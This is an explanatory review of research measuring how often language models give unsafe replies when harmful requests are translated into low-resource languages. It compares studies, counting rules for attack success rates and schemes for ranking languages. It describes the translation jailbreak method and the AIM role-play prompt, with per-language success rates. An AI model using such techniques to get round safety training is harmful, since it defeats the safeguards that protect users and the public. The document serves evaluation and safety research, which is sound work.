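# How unsafe response rates vary with a language's resource level

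## What is measured when safety is compared across languages?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage one word fragment at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that have been trained further, in part to decline certain requests, such as help with a weapon or a fraud. They can converse in dozens of languages but do not decline such requests equally well in all of them. In 2023 several research groups found that models sometimes answered requests they had declined in English after a translation program put those requests into another language, and that this worked best in languages with little text online. A language's *resource level* is the amount of usable text in that language, above all text for training. Researchers usually sort languages into high-, mid- and low-resource; Italian is usually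 classed as high-resource and Zulu as low-resource.

Testing whether models respond less safely in languages with less available text requires reducing thousands of replies to a few percentages. Two careful teams can get very different percentages from the same replies.

### Safety training and refusal

Training comes in two stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text, most of it from the web, and picks up a working knowledge of many languages without being deliberately taught them. *Safety training* comes afterwards and uses far less data. The common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the language model until its replies get high predicted ratings. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reports that at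 companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, annotators then try to get past the safeguards (red-teaming) so that the developer can fix weaknesses before release. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a refusal mechanism, meaning that the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. Developers may also filter the model's inputs and outputs, so a researcher who queries a commercial service may be testing both the model and its filters.

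Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* that a model learns many languages in pretraining, but its later safety training focuses on English and fails to regulate its abilities in those languages properly. Yong, Menghini and Bach use the term *mismatched generalization* for cases where a model's abilities extend to a language but its safety training does not. This explanation is plausible, but in 2023 it was still mostly conjecture. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's training data secret, and Yong, Menghini and Bach say explicitly that they show how the safeguard fails, not why.

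Safety data is mostly in English, partly because producing it is expensive. People have to write the harmful requests and label the replies, and researchers who save money by generating the data with models have mostly done so in English, as Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) note in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. They reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main computational-linguistics venues between 2020 and 2024. In 2024, 118 safety papers dealt with English alone and 35 with another language or with several. Chinese came second, with about a tenth of the attention English got. About half of the English-only papers contain no mention that their language is English.

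The languages studied in papers may differ from those in companies' training data, and there is less evidence about what the companies do. Yong, Ermis and colleagues found 24 models with a published report among the top-ranking models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Twenty of these supported a wide range of languages, but only five reported safety training and red-teaming in more than one language.

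### One request through the procedure

Suppose a developer has forbidden its model to explain how to repaint a garden gate, and a research team wants to know whether the model obeys the ban in Swahili.

The team starts with an English prompt, such as "Explain how to repaint a garden gate," and translates it into another language, such as Swahili. Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate for this step, while Deng and colleagues had help from native speakers for their main experiment. The team then sends the translated prompt to the model and records the reply. Many teams switch off the randomness in the model's choice of words so that each prompt yields one stable reply. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, instead collected ten replies to each prompt at each of several settings, because a model may refuse on one try and comply on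 the next.

The judge may read the Swahili reply badly or not at all, so many teams translate it into English and have the judge label the translation. The judge may be a person, as in the study by Yong, Menghini and Bach, or another language model with written instructions.

If the model lists the steps (sand, prime, paint), the reply fulfils the request. If it apologises and declines, the reply is a refusal. If it does neither, and instead writes about the history of gardens or translates the prompt into English, the reply is a *deflection*. Yong, Menghini and Bach report similar replies from GPT-4, which sometimes answered a prompt in a low-resource language by naming the language and translating the sentence, and sometimes mistook the word "script", meaning a computer program, for the script of a play.

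Now take 100 forbidden requests and put them to the model in English and in a low-resource language. The counts here are invented.

| | English | Low-resource language |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that fulfil the request | 6 | 9 |
| Refusals | 92 | 51 |
| Deflections | 2 | 40 |
| "Success" if only fulfilled requests count | 6% | 9% |
| "Success" if every non-refusal counts | 8% | 49% |
| "Success" if deflections drop out of the total | 6% | 15% |

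The *refusal rate* is 92% in English and 51% in the other language, and the deflection rate is 2% and 40%. The *unsafe response rate* is the share of replies that the judge labels harmful, which is 6% and 9% if only the fulfilled requests are harmful. The *attack success rate* is the share of requests that get past refusal, but teams interpret this differently, so they can correctly calculate different results from the same replies. One team counts only fulfilled requests and reports a rise by half, from 6% to 9%. Another counts every reply that is not a refusal and reports a sixfold rise, from 8% to 49%. A third excludes the deflections as missing data and reports 15% for the other language (9 divided by 60).

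The formula that Mazeika and colleagues give for the attack success rate tucks this choice into a single symbol. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(r_i, y)$$

where $N$ is the number of test prompts, $r_i$ is the model's reply to prompt $i$, $y$ is the harmful behaviour that the prompts aim at, and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Everything depends on what $c$ accepts.

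*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each reply to a harmful request one of three labels: fulfilled, refused or deflected. GPT-3.5 fulfilled 39.9% of the requests in English and an average of 38.1% in six African languages, so by that measure it was slightly safer in the African languages. But it refused 56.3% of the requests in English and only 17.8% in the African languages, so the share it did not refuse was 43.7% in English and 82.2% in the African languages. If deflections are excluded from the total, the share fulfilled is about 41% in English and about 68% in the African languages.

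*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) argues against counting every non-refusal as a success, because a reply without an explicit refusal may contain nothing useful. It found that existing automated methods overstated success compared with human judgment. Its own widely cited scoring method, whose wording *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, separately rates whether the model refused, how convincing the reply was and how specific it was.

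The stricter count seems right for measuring harm, but it can mislead a study of how refusal varies across languages. A model that misunderstood a Swahili prompt has not refused it, and may well comply once its Swahili improves. Akinode and colleagues saw a hint of this in Amharic. Between Grok-3 and its successor Grok-4.3, deflections on one set of prompts with African settings fell from about 50% to 27%, while fulfilled requests rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. If a study reports only one of the three shares, readers can't tell refusal from misunderstanding.

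Even with three labels, some replies are hard to classify. If a model replies that it does not understand the language, Yong, Menghini and Bach count this as a refusal because they see it as an implicit safeguard, but it fits better as a deflection under the TukaBench definitions. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) used a judge that labelled each reply either safe or unsafe, with no category for deflection, so harmless nonsense counts as safe. Deng and colleagues labelled "invalid" replies separately but kept them in the total. Zhang and colleagues treated invalid replies as missing. This hardly affects their results, because only 0.7% of their replies were invalid or missing, but the same rule would remove 44% of GPT-3.5's replies in the African languages.

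### The prompt sets

Most of the evidence comes from a few prompt collections. AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, has 520 harmful instructions in English. Yong, Menghini and Bach translated all of them into twelve languages. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 that use only text and 110 that involve an image, in seven categories including cybercrime and harassment.

Deng and colleagues built the multilingual set MultiJail from 315 English prompts, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a red-teaming collection by Anthropic. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine other languages, three from each resource tier, bringing the total to 3,150.

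XSafety, from Wang and colleagues, is larger, with 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, covering 14 kinds of safety issue. Google Translate produced the draft translations, and professional translators proofread them twice. The team chose widely spoken languages, so Bengali and Hindi are "low-resource" only in that they make up little of the pretraining data. Much of the material is milder than AdvBench's, including insults, jokes in poor taste, and multiple-choice questions about physical safety.

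Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced PolyRefuse in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate and tested 572 harmful prompts per language. TukaBench has 986 prompts in each of seven African languages. Some were translated from an English benchmark, and others mention African places and institutions.

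Comparing a percentage from one of these sets with a percentage from another is not very informative, because the prompts differ in how harmful they are, and some in the wider literature are barely harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten supposedly forbidden prompts on political activities from a widely used English collection. Complying with only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly fine. A model that answers such prompts has not necessarily failed. Comparisons across languages are more reliable when every language gets the same prompts.

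### What a dose-response claim requires

Some comparisons test whether the unsafe response rate rises consistently as a language's resource level falls. This is a stronger claim than "models are less safe in Zulu than in English", and it needs more evidence.

A study must first rank languages by resource level, ideally by how much text in each language a given model saw in pretraining. Developers seldom publish this, so researchers use a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public crawl of the web, as *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) explains. This measure gives a language the same resource level for every model, regardless of what each model was trained on. A study also needs enough levels and enough languages at each. Two levels can show a difference but not the shape of a curve, and if a level contains only one language, the study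 cannot separate the effect of the level from the peculiarities of that language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out that Yoruba is the only unambiguously low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so a bad result in Yoruba may be due to scarce text or to other features of the language. The 2026 extension of PolyRefuse to 23 languages, six of them low-resource, partly addresses this problem.

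An unsafe response rate has to measure the same thing in every language being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless use of attack success rates to a drug trial that compares two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other. Changing the counting rule between languages would be the same kind of error, and so would using a judge that makes more mistakes in some languages than in others. Reply length also matters. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens (word fragments) a model generates could shift the success rate by up to 30% under older judges that only searched for set phrases.

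Rates pooled across languages are easier to misread. Alongside the rates for single languages, Yong, Menghini and Bach and Deng and colleagues report a combined rate, which counts a request as successful if it gets through in at least one language of a group. If 10% of requests got through in each of four languages, independently of one another, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. This measures how often an attacker who tries one language after another would succeed, not how safe the model is in any one of them, so it isn't comparable to a rate for English alone.

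Researchers can't assign a language's resource level the way they assign doses in a drug trial, so other differences between languages vary along with it. Low-resource languages tend to get worse machine translation and less reliable judges, some use a non-Latin script, and many differ greatly from English in grammar. Any of these could by itself raise or lower the measured rate of unsafe responses.

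Zhang and colleagues try to pull such causes apart statistically, with a method that comes from educational testing. They treat each model as a test-taker and each prompt as a test item, and write the probability of a safe reply as

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The general safety of model $j$ is $\theta_j$, and $\delta_{jL}$ is its particular strength or weakness in language $L$. $\beta_i$ is how hard prompt $i$ is to handle safely in English, $\gamma_L$ is the difficulty that language $L$ adds to every prompt, and $\tau_{iL}$ is any remaining difficulty specific to prompt $i$ in language $L$, such as that caused by a bad translation. $\alpha_i$ reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. For English, $\delta$, $\gamma$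 and $\tau$ are all zero. A plain attack success rate combines all of these into one figure.

Resource level does not appear in the formula. A researcher would have to estimate the terms and then check whether $\gamma_L$ rises, or $\delta_{jL}$ falls, as a language's share of text gets smaller. The languages would still differ in other ways. A more direct test is to train one model on more Swahili and then repeat the same Swahili requests, which changes the amount of training text while keeping the language fixed.

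## How do researchers decide whether a language is high-, mid- or low-resource?

Researchers rarely know how much text or how many safety examples a model was trained on in each language, so they rank languages by indirect measures. These measures give different rankings even for widely spoken languages. Swahili is low-resource in one safety benchmark, mid-low in another, and high-resource in a classification that a third study uses.

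### Share of the web

Deng and colleagues sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, which they describe as the main pretraining data for most large language models. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those between 0.1% and 1% are mid-resource, and those below 0.1% are low-resource. They took these cut-offs from an earlier evaluation of ChatGPT by Viet Dac Lai and colleagues. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* applies the same cut-offs to its 23 languages.

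The same cut-offs can still produce very different tiers, because each team chooses which languages to test. Deng and colleagues began with ten low-resource languages, seven of them from South Asia: Bengali, Tamil, Urdu, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Gujarati. The six in the 2026 study are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, of which only Swahili and Burmese were also among Deng and colleagues' ten.

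The percentage is based on a count of web pages. Thom Vaughan, an engineer at the Common Crawl Foundation, says that since August 2018 a program called Compact Language Detector 2 has labelled each page with up to three of the 160 languages it can identify. According to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated and unreviewed report, a page counts only towards the first language on its label. So a long article and a one-line page count equally, and a page labelled first as English and second as Swahili adds nothing to Swahili's share. The report's recent figures need the same caution. In the crawl numbered 2026-34, 122 language codes were each below 0.1% of pages. Gujarati had 0.0127% and Amharic 0.0046%, although Gujarati has about 65 million native speakers and Amharic about 35 million.

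A more serious problem is that web share is the same for every model, although developers can filter the crawl, add other sources and give some languages extra weight. In Deng and colleagues' own results, web share gives the wrong order for SeaLLM-v2, a model for Southeast Asia whose developers gave it further training in several of the region's languages, including Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese. On the MultiJail prompts, 6% of its replies in Javanese were unsafe, against 26% in Bengali and 30% in Swahili, though all three languages are low-resource by web share. Its Javanese replies were even safer than those in Korean (13% unsafe) and Arabic (19%), which are mid-resource, so it isn't useful to class Javanese as low-resource for this model.

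SeaLLM-v2's extra training included both more text and worked examples of good replies, so it is impossible to tell from its results which of the two helped. The same problem affects the whole subject, because pretraining text and safety-training data are different quantities. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists two separate causes of weak safety: uneven coverage of languages in pretraining, and a lack of native-language preference data, meaning people's judgments of which of two replies is better. Languages with one shortage probably tend to have the other, so web share is a tolerable way to rank languages. It is a poor way to explain why their unsafe response rates differ, because those rates would rise as web share fell whether the model lacked text or safety examples.

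### Wikipedia pages, datasets and translated sentences

Language technology researchers had other classifications before anyone tested chatbots for safety. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted 2,485 languages into six classes by the number of Wikipedia pages, which measured raw text, and the number of labelled datasets in two catalogues, LDC and ELRA. Labelled data is data that people have annotated or matched up for a task such as translation or question answering. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) reprints the classes with further examples, including Hindi and Urdu.

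| Class | Name | Languages | Typical resources | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | Virtually no raw text | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Fijian |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | A small set of labelled datasets | Swahili, Amharic, Zulu |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | Bengali, Indonesian, Urdu |
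| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | Much raw text, less labelled data than class 5 | Korean, Hindi, Vietnamese |
| 5 | The Winners | 7 | Plenty of both | English, Spanish, Japanese |

The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's resource level. Joshi and colleagues compare two unnamed national languages, one with 29 million native speakers and the other with 18 million. The first has 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 items in language resource catalogues, while the second has 5,500 articles and two items.

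The six classes pose a problem for studies of chatbots because they mix the counts of raw text and labelled data. A chat model learns a language mostly from raw text, but class 2 differs from class 1 chiefly in having more labelled data, so a class 2 language may not have more raw text than a class 1 language. Joshi and colleagues also counted every dataset as one unit, whatever its size, because different tasks need such different amounts of data that totals are hard to compare. A translation system needs millions of examples, while a question-answering system needs perhaps 100,000. But the number of datasets is a poor measure of the number of words. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), which puts Swahili and most other African languages in classes 0 to 2, argues for revising the classes by the amount of text in Common Crawl.

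*Some Languages are More Equal than Others* gives Slovene, an official language of the European Union, as an example of class 0, which looks like a data error. A safety study that copied the class without checking it would repeat the error.

*No Language Left Behind* (2022), the paper on Meta's translation system NLLB, uses a single threshold. A language is low-resource if it has fewer than a million sentences with a translation into any one of the system's other languages. By that rule, 150 of the system's languages are low-resource. *From LLM to NMT* (2024) adds a second threshold, classing a language as very low-resource if it has fewer than 100,000 sentence pairs.

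NLLB classifies languages by their number of translated sentence pairs, which suits a translation system but gives strange results for a chatbot. Swahili, Zulu, Xhosa and Tswana count as high-resource, while Norwegian Bokmål, Tamil and Telugu count as low-resource. A chatbot can also learn from untranslated text, and a language can have a great deal of that even if it has few sentence pairs.

The classification still matters for safety research because *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare nine high-resource languages, including Turkish, with a low-resource group that included Hausa, Javanese and Urdu. The paper names ten low-resource languages, but it lists Halh Mongolian as two, "Halh" and "Mongolian", and the results cover nine.

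### Tiers by judgment, and accuracy as a substitute

Some teams assign languages to tiers using their own judgment. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) divides 18 languages into high, mid-high, mid-low and low tiers based on how much training data current models have in each language, but gives no numerical cut-offs. This kind of judgment can account for factors that a page count misses, but other teams can't check it or work out which tier another language belongs in.

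Swahili's placement in *Minionese* noticeably affects the results. Ifebi and colleagues put it in the mid-low tier with Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi, but found that its results differed from those of the other three. Under plain translation, Qwen2.5 failed to refuse 96% of the harmful prompts in Swahili, more than in Yoruba (75%) or Scottish Gaelic (90%), both in the low tier. Because the mid-low tier has only four languages, Swahili accounts for 24 percentage points of Qwen2.5's average there. The Common Crawl cut-offs would have put Swahili in the low tier, and the mid-low tier would have looked safer.

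None of these schemes accounts for how well a model has learned a language from its training text. In *Interference Matrix*, Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025) trained small models to fill in missing words in 83 languages, with a million text samples for each. The models did so poorly on Kurdish, Japanese and Chinese that the team treated these languages as outliers, although Japanese and Chinese have more text online than nearly all other languages. The languages that NLLB calls low-resource also lost more accuracy when they shared a model with a second language, and Alastruey and colleagues suspect that their text was of lower quality. The models had only two layers, and their errors aren't strictly comparable between languages whose text splits into different numbers of tokens, so the exact ranking means little. But the experiment does show that how well a model learns a language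 depends on more than the amount of text.

Researchers could instead ask the model the same comprehension questions in every language and use its accuracy in place of resource level. Accuracy reflects the model's actual training mix, the quality of the text and any benefit from related languages, none of which web share captures. But accuracy depends on more than resources, so any link between low accuracy and unsafe replies would concern the model's competence in a language rather than the amount of text available.

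Shen and colleagues report a measure close to a competence score, the "following rate", which is the share of replies that are relevant to the prompt. For GPT-4 it was between 98% and 100% in the high-resource languages, and between 65% (Kamba) and 82% (Armenian) in the low-resource ones. They did not use it to sort languages, and doing so would be risky because they calculated it from the same replies as the harmful rate. If the judge mistook clumsy harmful replies for irrelevant ones, both rates would fall. A separate test with harmless questions would avoid this problem.

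### Languages that change tier

The table below compares three schemes that safety studies have used. The Common Crawl column combines the two studies that apply those cut-offs, which assign the same level to every language they both tested. A dash means the studies in that column did not test the language.

| Language | Common Crawl share (Deng and colleagues; *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*) | Translated sentences (*No Language Left Behind*) | Own judgment (Ifebi and colleagues) |
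|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Low | High | Mid-low |
| Bengali | Low | High | – |
| Zulu | – | High | Low |
| Turkish | – | High | Mid-low |
| Hindi | Mid | High | Mid-low |
| Indonesian | Mid | High | Mid-low |
| Thai | Mid | High | – |
| Korean | Mid | High | Mid-high |
| Russian | High | High | Mid-high |
| Javanese | Low | Low | Low |
| Yoruba | Low | Low | Low |

Some of the disagreement is only about labels. A four-tier scheme has no single "mid" tier, and Korean is somewhere in the middle in two of the three columns. NLLB has only two tiers, so it had to class Thai as either high- or low-resource. But Swahili, Bengali and Zulu are each at the bottom of one scheme and at the top of another, which renaming the tiers would not reconcile.

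Chinese, German, French and Spanish are high-resource in all three schemes, and Javanese and Yoruba are low-resource in all three, so comparing German with Yoruba compares a high-resource language with a low-resource one whichever scheme is used. Claims about mid-resource languages depend more on the scheme. Hindi, Indonesian, Korean and Arabic are in a middle tier in both schemes that have one, but NLLB has no middle tier and classes all four as high-resource. Russian and Swahili are in a middle tier only in *Minionese*.

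### Five languages under two schemes

Changing the scheme used to classify languages can change the unsafe response rate for a resource level, even when the replies are the same. Deng and colleagues published rates for each language in MultiJail, so the same rates can be grouped under two schemes. The five languages here show the effect. Their rates are for harmful requests with no added instructions to get round the safeguards.

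| Language | ChatGPT, unsafe | GPT-4, unsafe | Tier by Common Crawl | Tier by NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.22% | 3.49% | High | High |
| Thai | 18.10% | 5.08% | Mid | High |
| Bengali | 28.25% | 12.70% | Low | High |
| Swahili | 7.94% | 6.35% | Low | High |
| Javanese | 8.57% | 11.43% | Low | Low |

The choice of classification changes which tier has the higher unsafe response rate for ChatGPT. When languages are classified by their share of Common Crawl, the low-resource languages are Bengali (28.25%), Swahili (7.94%) and Javanese (8.57%), with a mean of 14.9%, and the only high-resource language is Chinese, at 2.22%. The NLLB classification also counts Thai (18.10%), Bengali and Swahili as high-resource. This raises the high-resource mean to 14.1% and leaves Javanese as the only low-resource language, at 8.57%.

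| Model and scheme | High | Mid | Low | Low minus high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Common Crawl | 2.2% | 18.1% | 14.9% | +12.7 points |
| ChatGPT, NLLB | 14.1% | – | 8.6% | −5.6 points |
| GPT-4, Common Crawl | 3.5% | 5.1% | 10.2% | +6.7 points |
| GPT-4, NLLB | 6.9% | – | 11.4% | +4.5 points |

ChatGPT is either much less safe or somewhat safer in low-resource languages, depending on the classification scheme. GPT-4's gap shrinks by about a third when the scheme changes but does not reverse.

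Using only five languages overstates the effect. With all nine of MultiJail's non-English languages, ChatGPT's gap falls from 10.6 points under Common Crawl to −1.8 under NLLB, and GPT-4's falls from 6.6 to 6.2. Javanese is still the only low-resource language under NLLB, so the results for that tier are weak evidence about low-resource languages in general.

Deng and colleagues may still have sorted their languages correctly, since web share is surely closer to what a chatbot learned from than a count of translated sentences is. But the example shows how much one language can change a tier's average. Without Bengali, ChatGPT's low-resource mean in MultiJail would be 8.3%, below the mid-resource mean of 11.3%. Vietnamese, which is high-resource by web share, has the same rate as Swahili, 7.94%.

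### Three bins for a range of many thousandfold

Dividing languages into three tiers would lose information even if the measure of resources were ideal. In Common Crawl, the middle tier covers a tenfold range of shares, from 0.1% to 1%. The low tier has no lower limit and covers more than a thousandfold range, since Keenable lists eight language codes, including Cherokee and Kashmiri, whose share rounds to 0.0000%. Gujarati has nearly three times Amharic's share, yet both are in the same tier.

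The cutoffs also put a language with 0.11% of the crawl in the same tier as one with 0.9%, but in a different tier from one with 0.09%. The shares themselves change from crawl to crawl. Vaughan reports that Common Crawl has been collecting web addresses in languages other than English since October 2024 to improve its coverage, and that volunteers have contributed over 4,700 of them. A language near a cutoff could therefore change tier without any change to existing models.

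Wide tiers also distort the shape of the relation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unsafe rate rises by 5 percentage points with every tenfold drop in web share:

$$u(s) = 5 - 5\log_{10} s$$

Here $s$ is the share in percent and $u$ is the unsafe rate in percent. The rule is smooth. Suppose two teams test it, each using a high-resource language with 5% of the crawl and a mid-resource language with 0.3%. The rule gives unsafe rates of 1.5% and 7.6%, a difference of about 6 percentage points. The first team's low-resource language has a share of 0.05%, and the second team's has 0.0005%.

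| | High | Mid | Low | Step from high to mid | Step from mid to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 1.5% | 7.6% | 11.5% | 6.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Second team | 1.5% | 7.6% | 21.5% | 6.1 points | 13.9 points |

Suppose two teams both follow the Common Crawl cut-offs correctly, but one tests a language near the top of the low tier and the other tests one much further down. On a chart with three evenly spaced tiers, the first team would see the rise in unsafe responses level off, and the second would see a sharp increase below some threshold. The apparent bend comes entirely from which low-tier language each team chose.

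A team can avoid most of this by reporting each language's share next to its unsafe rate and plotting the rate against the share on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold drop in share takes up the same width. Languages with a recorded share of zero cannot be plotted on this scale, so they need either a better count or a separate group. The plot would also show which languages depart from the trend, and readers could then ask whether writing system or grammar helps explain why.

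## What did the first comparisons by resource level find?

Four studies from late 2023 and early 2024 produced the figures that people still quote. All four tested OpenAI's models of the time and found much higher unsafe response rates in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The size of the gap varied widely, partly because the studies' designs differed so much.

| Study | Models | Languages besides English | Prompts per language | Translation of prompts | Judge |
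|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | GPT-4 | 12, three tiers | 520 (AdvBench) | Google Translate | People |
| Deng and colleagues, pilot | ChatGPT | 30, three tiers | 15 | Google Translate | People, GPT-4 |
| Deng and colleagues, main test | ChatGPT, GPT-4, three open models | 9, three tiers | 315 (MultiJail) | Native speakers | GPT-4 |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-4, Llama 2 | 18, two tiers | From AdvBench | Meta's NLLB | GPT-4 |
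| Wang and colleagues | ChatGPT, PaLM-2, Llama 2, Vicuna | 9, no tiers | 2,800 (XSafety) | Google Translate, then professional proofreaders | ChatGPT |

### GPT-4 in twelve languages

Yong and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They grouped Joshi and colleagues' six language classes into three tiers, with classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as mid-resource, and classes 4 and 5 as high-resource. This makes Hindi and Arabic high-resource and Bengali mid-resource, each one tier higher than under the Common Crawl cut-offs.

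Human annotators read the replies in English translation. They counted a request as bypassing the model's safeguards if the reply stayed on topic and either encouraged the harm or offered at least one applicable step towards it.

| Tier | Language | Got through | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% |
| High | Italian | 0.58% | 99.23% | 0.19% |
| High | Chinese | 2.69% | 95.96% | 1.35% |
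| High | Arabic | 3.65% | 93.85% | 2.50% |
| High | Hindi | 6.54% | 91.92% | 1.54% |
| Mid | Ukrainian | 2.31% | 95.96% | 1.73% |
| Mid | Hebrew | 7.12% | 91.92% | 0.96% |
| Mid | Thai | 10.38% | 85.96% | 3.66% |
| Mid | Bengali | 13.27% | 80.77% | 5.96% |
| Low | Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |
| Low | Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Low | Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
| Low | Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |

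Leaving out English, the average unsafe response rate was 3.4% in the high tier, 8.3% in the middle tier and 35.2% in the low tier. Every low-resource language had a higher rate than every other language, though Guarani was only just above Bengali. The high and middle tiers overlapped, since Ukrainian had a lower rate than Chinese, Arabic and Hindi.

Refusals fell even more sharply than these rates suggest. GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the requests in Hmong, by far the lowest share in the table. But two-thirds of its Hmong replies were unclear, so fewer requests got through in Hmong than in Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Excluding unclear replies, 86% of requests got through in Hmong, 76% in Zulu, and about half in Scots Gaelic and Guarani. Which of these four languages was the least safe therefore depends on whether unclear replies are counted.

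The bar for success was also low, since a reply needed only one applicable step to count. Yong and colleagues judged many of the harmful replies coherent but less detailed than GPT-4's English replies to AIM, a popular role-play prompt for getting around refusals. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reports that an attempt to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result produced generally empty or incoherent replies.

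The rates also varied by topic, so an average over all topics can hide a serious failure on one of them. Yong and colleagues sorted the prompts into 16 topics, and low-resource languages had the highest combined rate in all but one. The exception was child sexual abuse material, where the middle tier equalled the low tier because many such prompts got through in Thai. Deng and colleagues also found differences by topic in ChatGPT. Its unsafe rate on weapons was much higher in Bengali than in the other languages, and its rate on substance abuse was much higher in Thai.

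### Where the figure of 79% comes from

The best-known number from Yong and colleagues, 79%, is the share of requests that got an unsafe response in at least one of the four low-resource languages.

| Tier | Average of single languages, without English | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3.4% | 10.96% |
| Mid | 8.3% | 21.92% |
| Low | 35.2% | 79.04% |

A combined rate can't be lower than the rate of any language in the group, because adding a language can add successes but can't remove any. In Zulu alone, 276 of the 520 requests got through. Another 135 failed in Zulu but got through in Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani, which brings the total to 411, or 79%.

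How much the combined rate exceeds the single rates depends on how much the successes overlap. If success in one language were independent of success in the others, the combined rate for the low tier would be

$$1 - (0.469 \times 0.569 \times 0.712 \times 0.840) \approx 84\%$$

where each factor is the share of requests that did not get through in one of the languages. The actual rate is slightly lower, so there was some tendency for the same requests to get through in several languages.

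In their introduction, Yong and colleagues contrast the 79% with a rate of under 1% in English, but the 79% comes from four attempts and the English rate from one. A review by Lemofouet and colleagues has a similar problem. It compares the combined 79% with a figure of under 15% for high-resource languages, but in the original paper, that is the upper limit for each individual high- or mid-resource language. Comparable rates still show a large gap between low- and high-resource languages, at 79% against 11% for combined rates and about 35% against 3% for single languages.

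The same caution applies to comparisons with other attacks. The AIM attack, used in English, succeeded on 55.77% of the requests, more than translation into any single language did.

### Plain requests to ChatGPT and GPT-4

Deng and colleagues began with a pilot in 30 languages, ten in each of three resource tiers based on the languages' share of the web. They gave ChatGPT 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, all written to get past safeguards. The average rate of unsafe replies was about 11% in the high-resource languages and about 55% in the low-resource ones. With only 15 prompts, each reply changes a language's rate by almost 7 percentage points, so the tier averages are more reliable than the rates for single languages.

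The pilot also checked GPT-4's reliability as a judge. People and GPT-4 labelled the same replies, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In the main test, GPT-4 was the only judge.

That test used 315 prompts in English and nine other languages. Its high-resource tier consists of Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and English appears separately here.

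| | English | High | Mid | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, plain request | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
| GPT-4, plain request | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |
| ChatGPT, with AIM | 72.06% | 81.90% | 81.48% | 79.37% |
| GPT-4, with AIM | 28.25% | 40.21% | 37.14% | 44.76% |

For plain requests, the unsafe response rate in low-resource languages was 3.4 times the rate in high-resource languages for ChatGPT and 2.8 times for GPT-4. This is the basis for the claim that harmful content is about three times as likely in low-resource languages. The team also ran the test three times with some randomness in ChatGPT's word choice, and the rates followed the same order, averaging 5.3% for high-resource, 12.6% for medium-resource and 16.5% for low-resource languages.

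A threefold gap is much smaller than the tenfold gap between single-language averages that Yong and colleagues found, even though both teams tested the same version of GPT-4. The choice of languages probably explains much of the difference. The two studies found similar rates for plain requests in the five languages besides English that both tested.

| GPT-4, plain request | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
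|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 0.95% |
| Italian | 0.58% | 2.54% |
| Chinese | 2.69% | 3.49% |
| Arabic | 3.65% | 3.49% |
| Thai | 10.38% | 5.08% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 12.70% |

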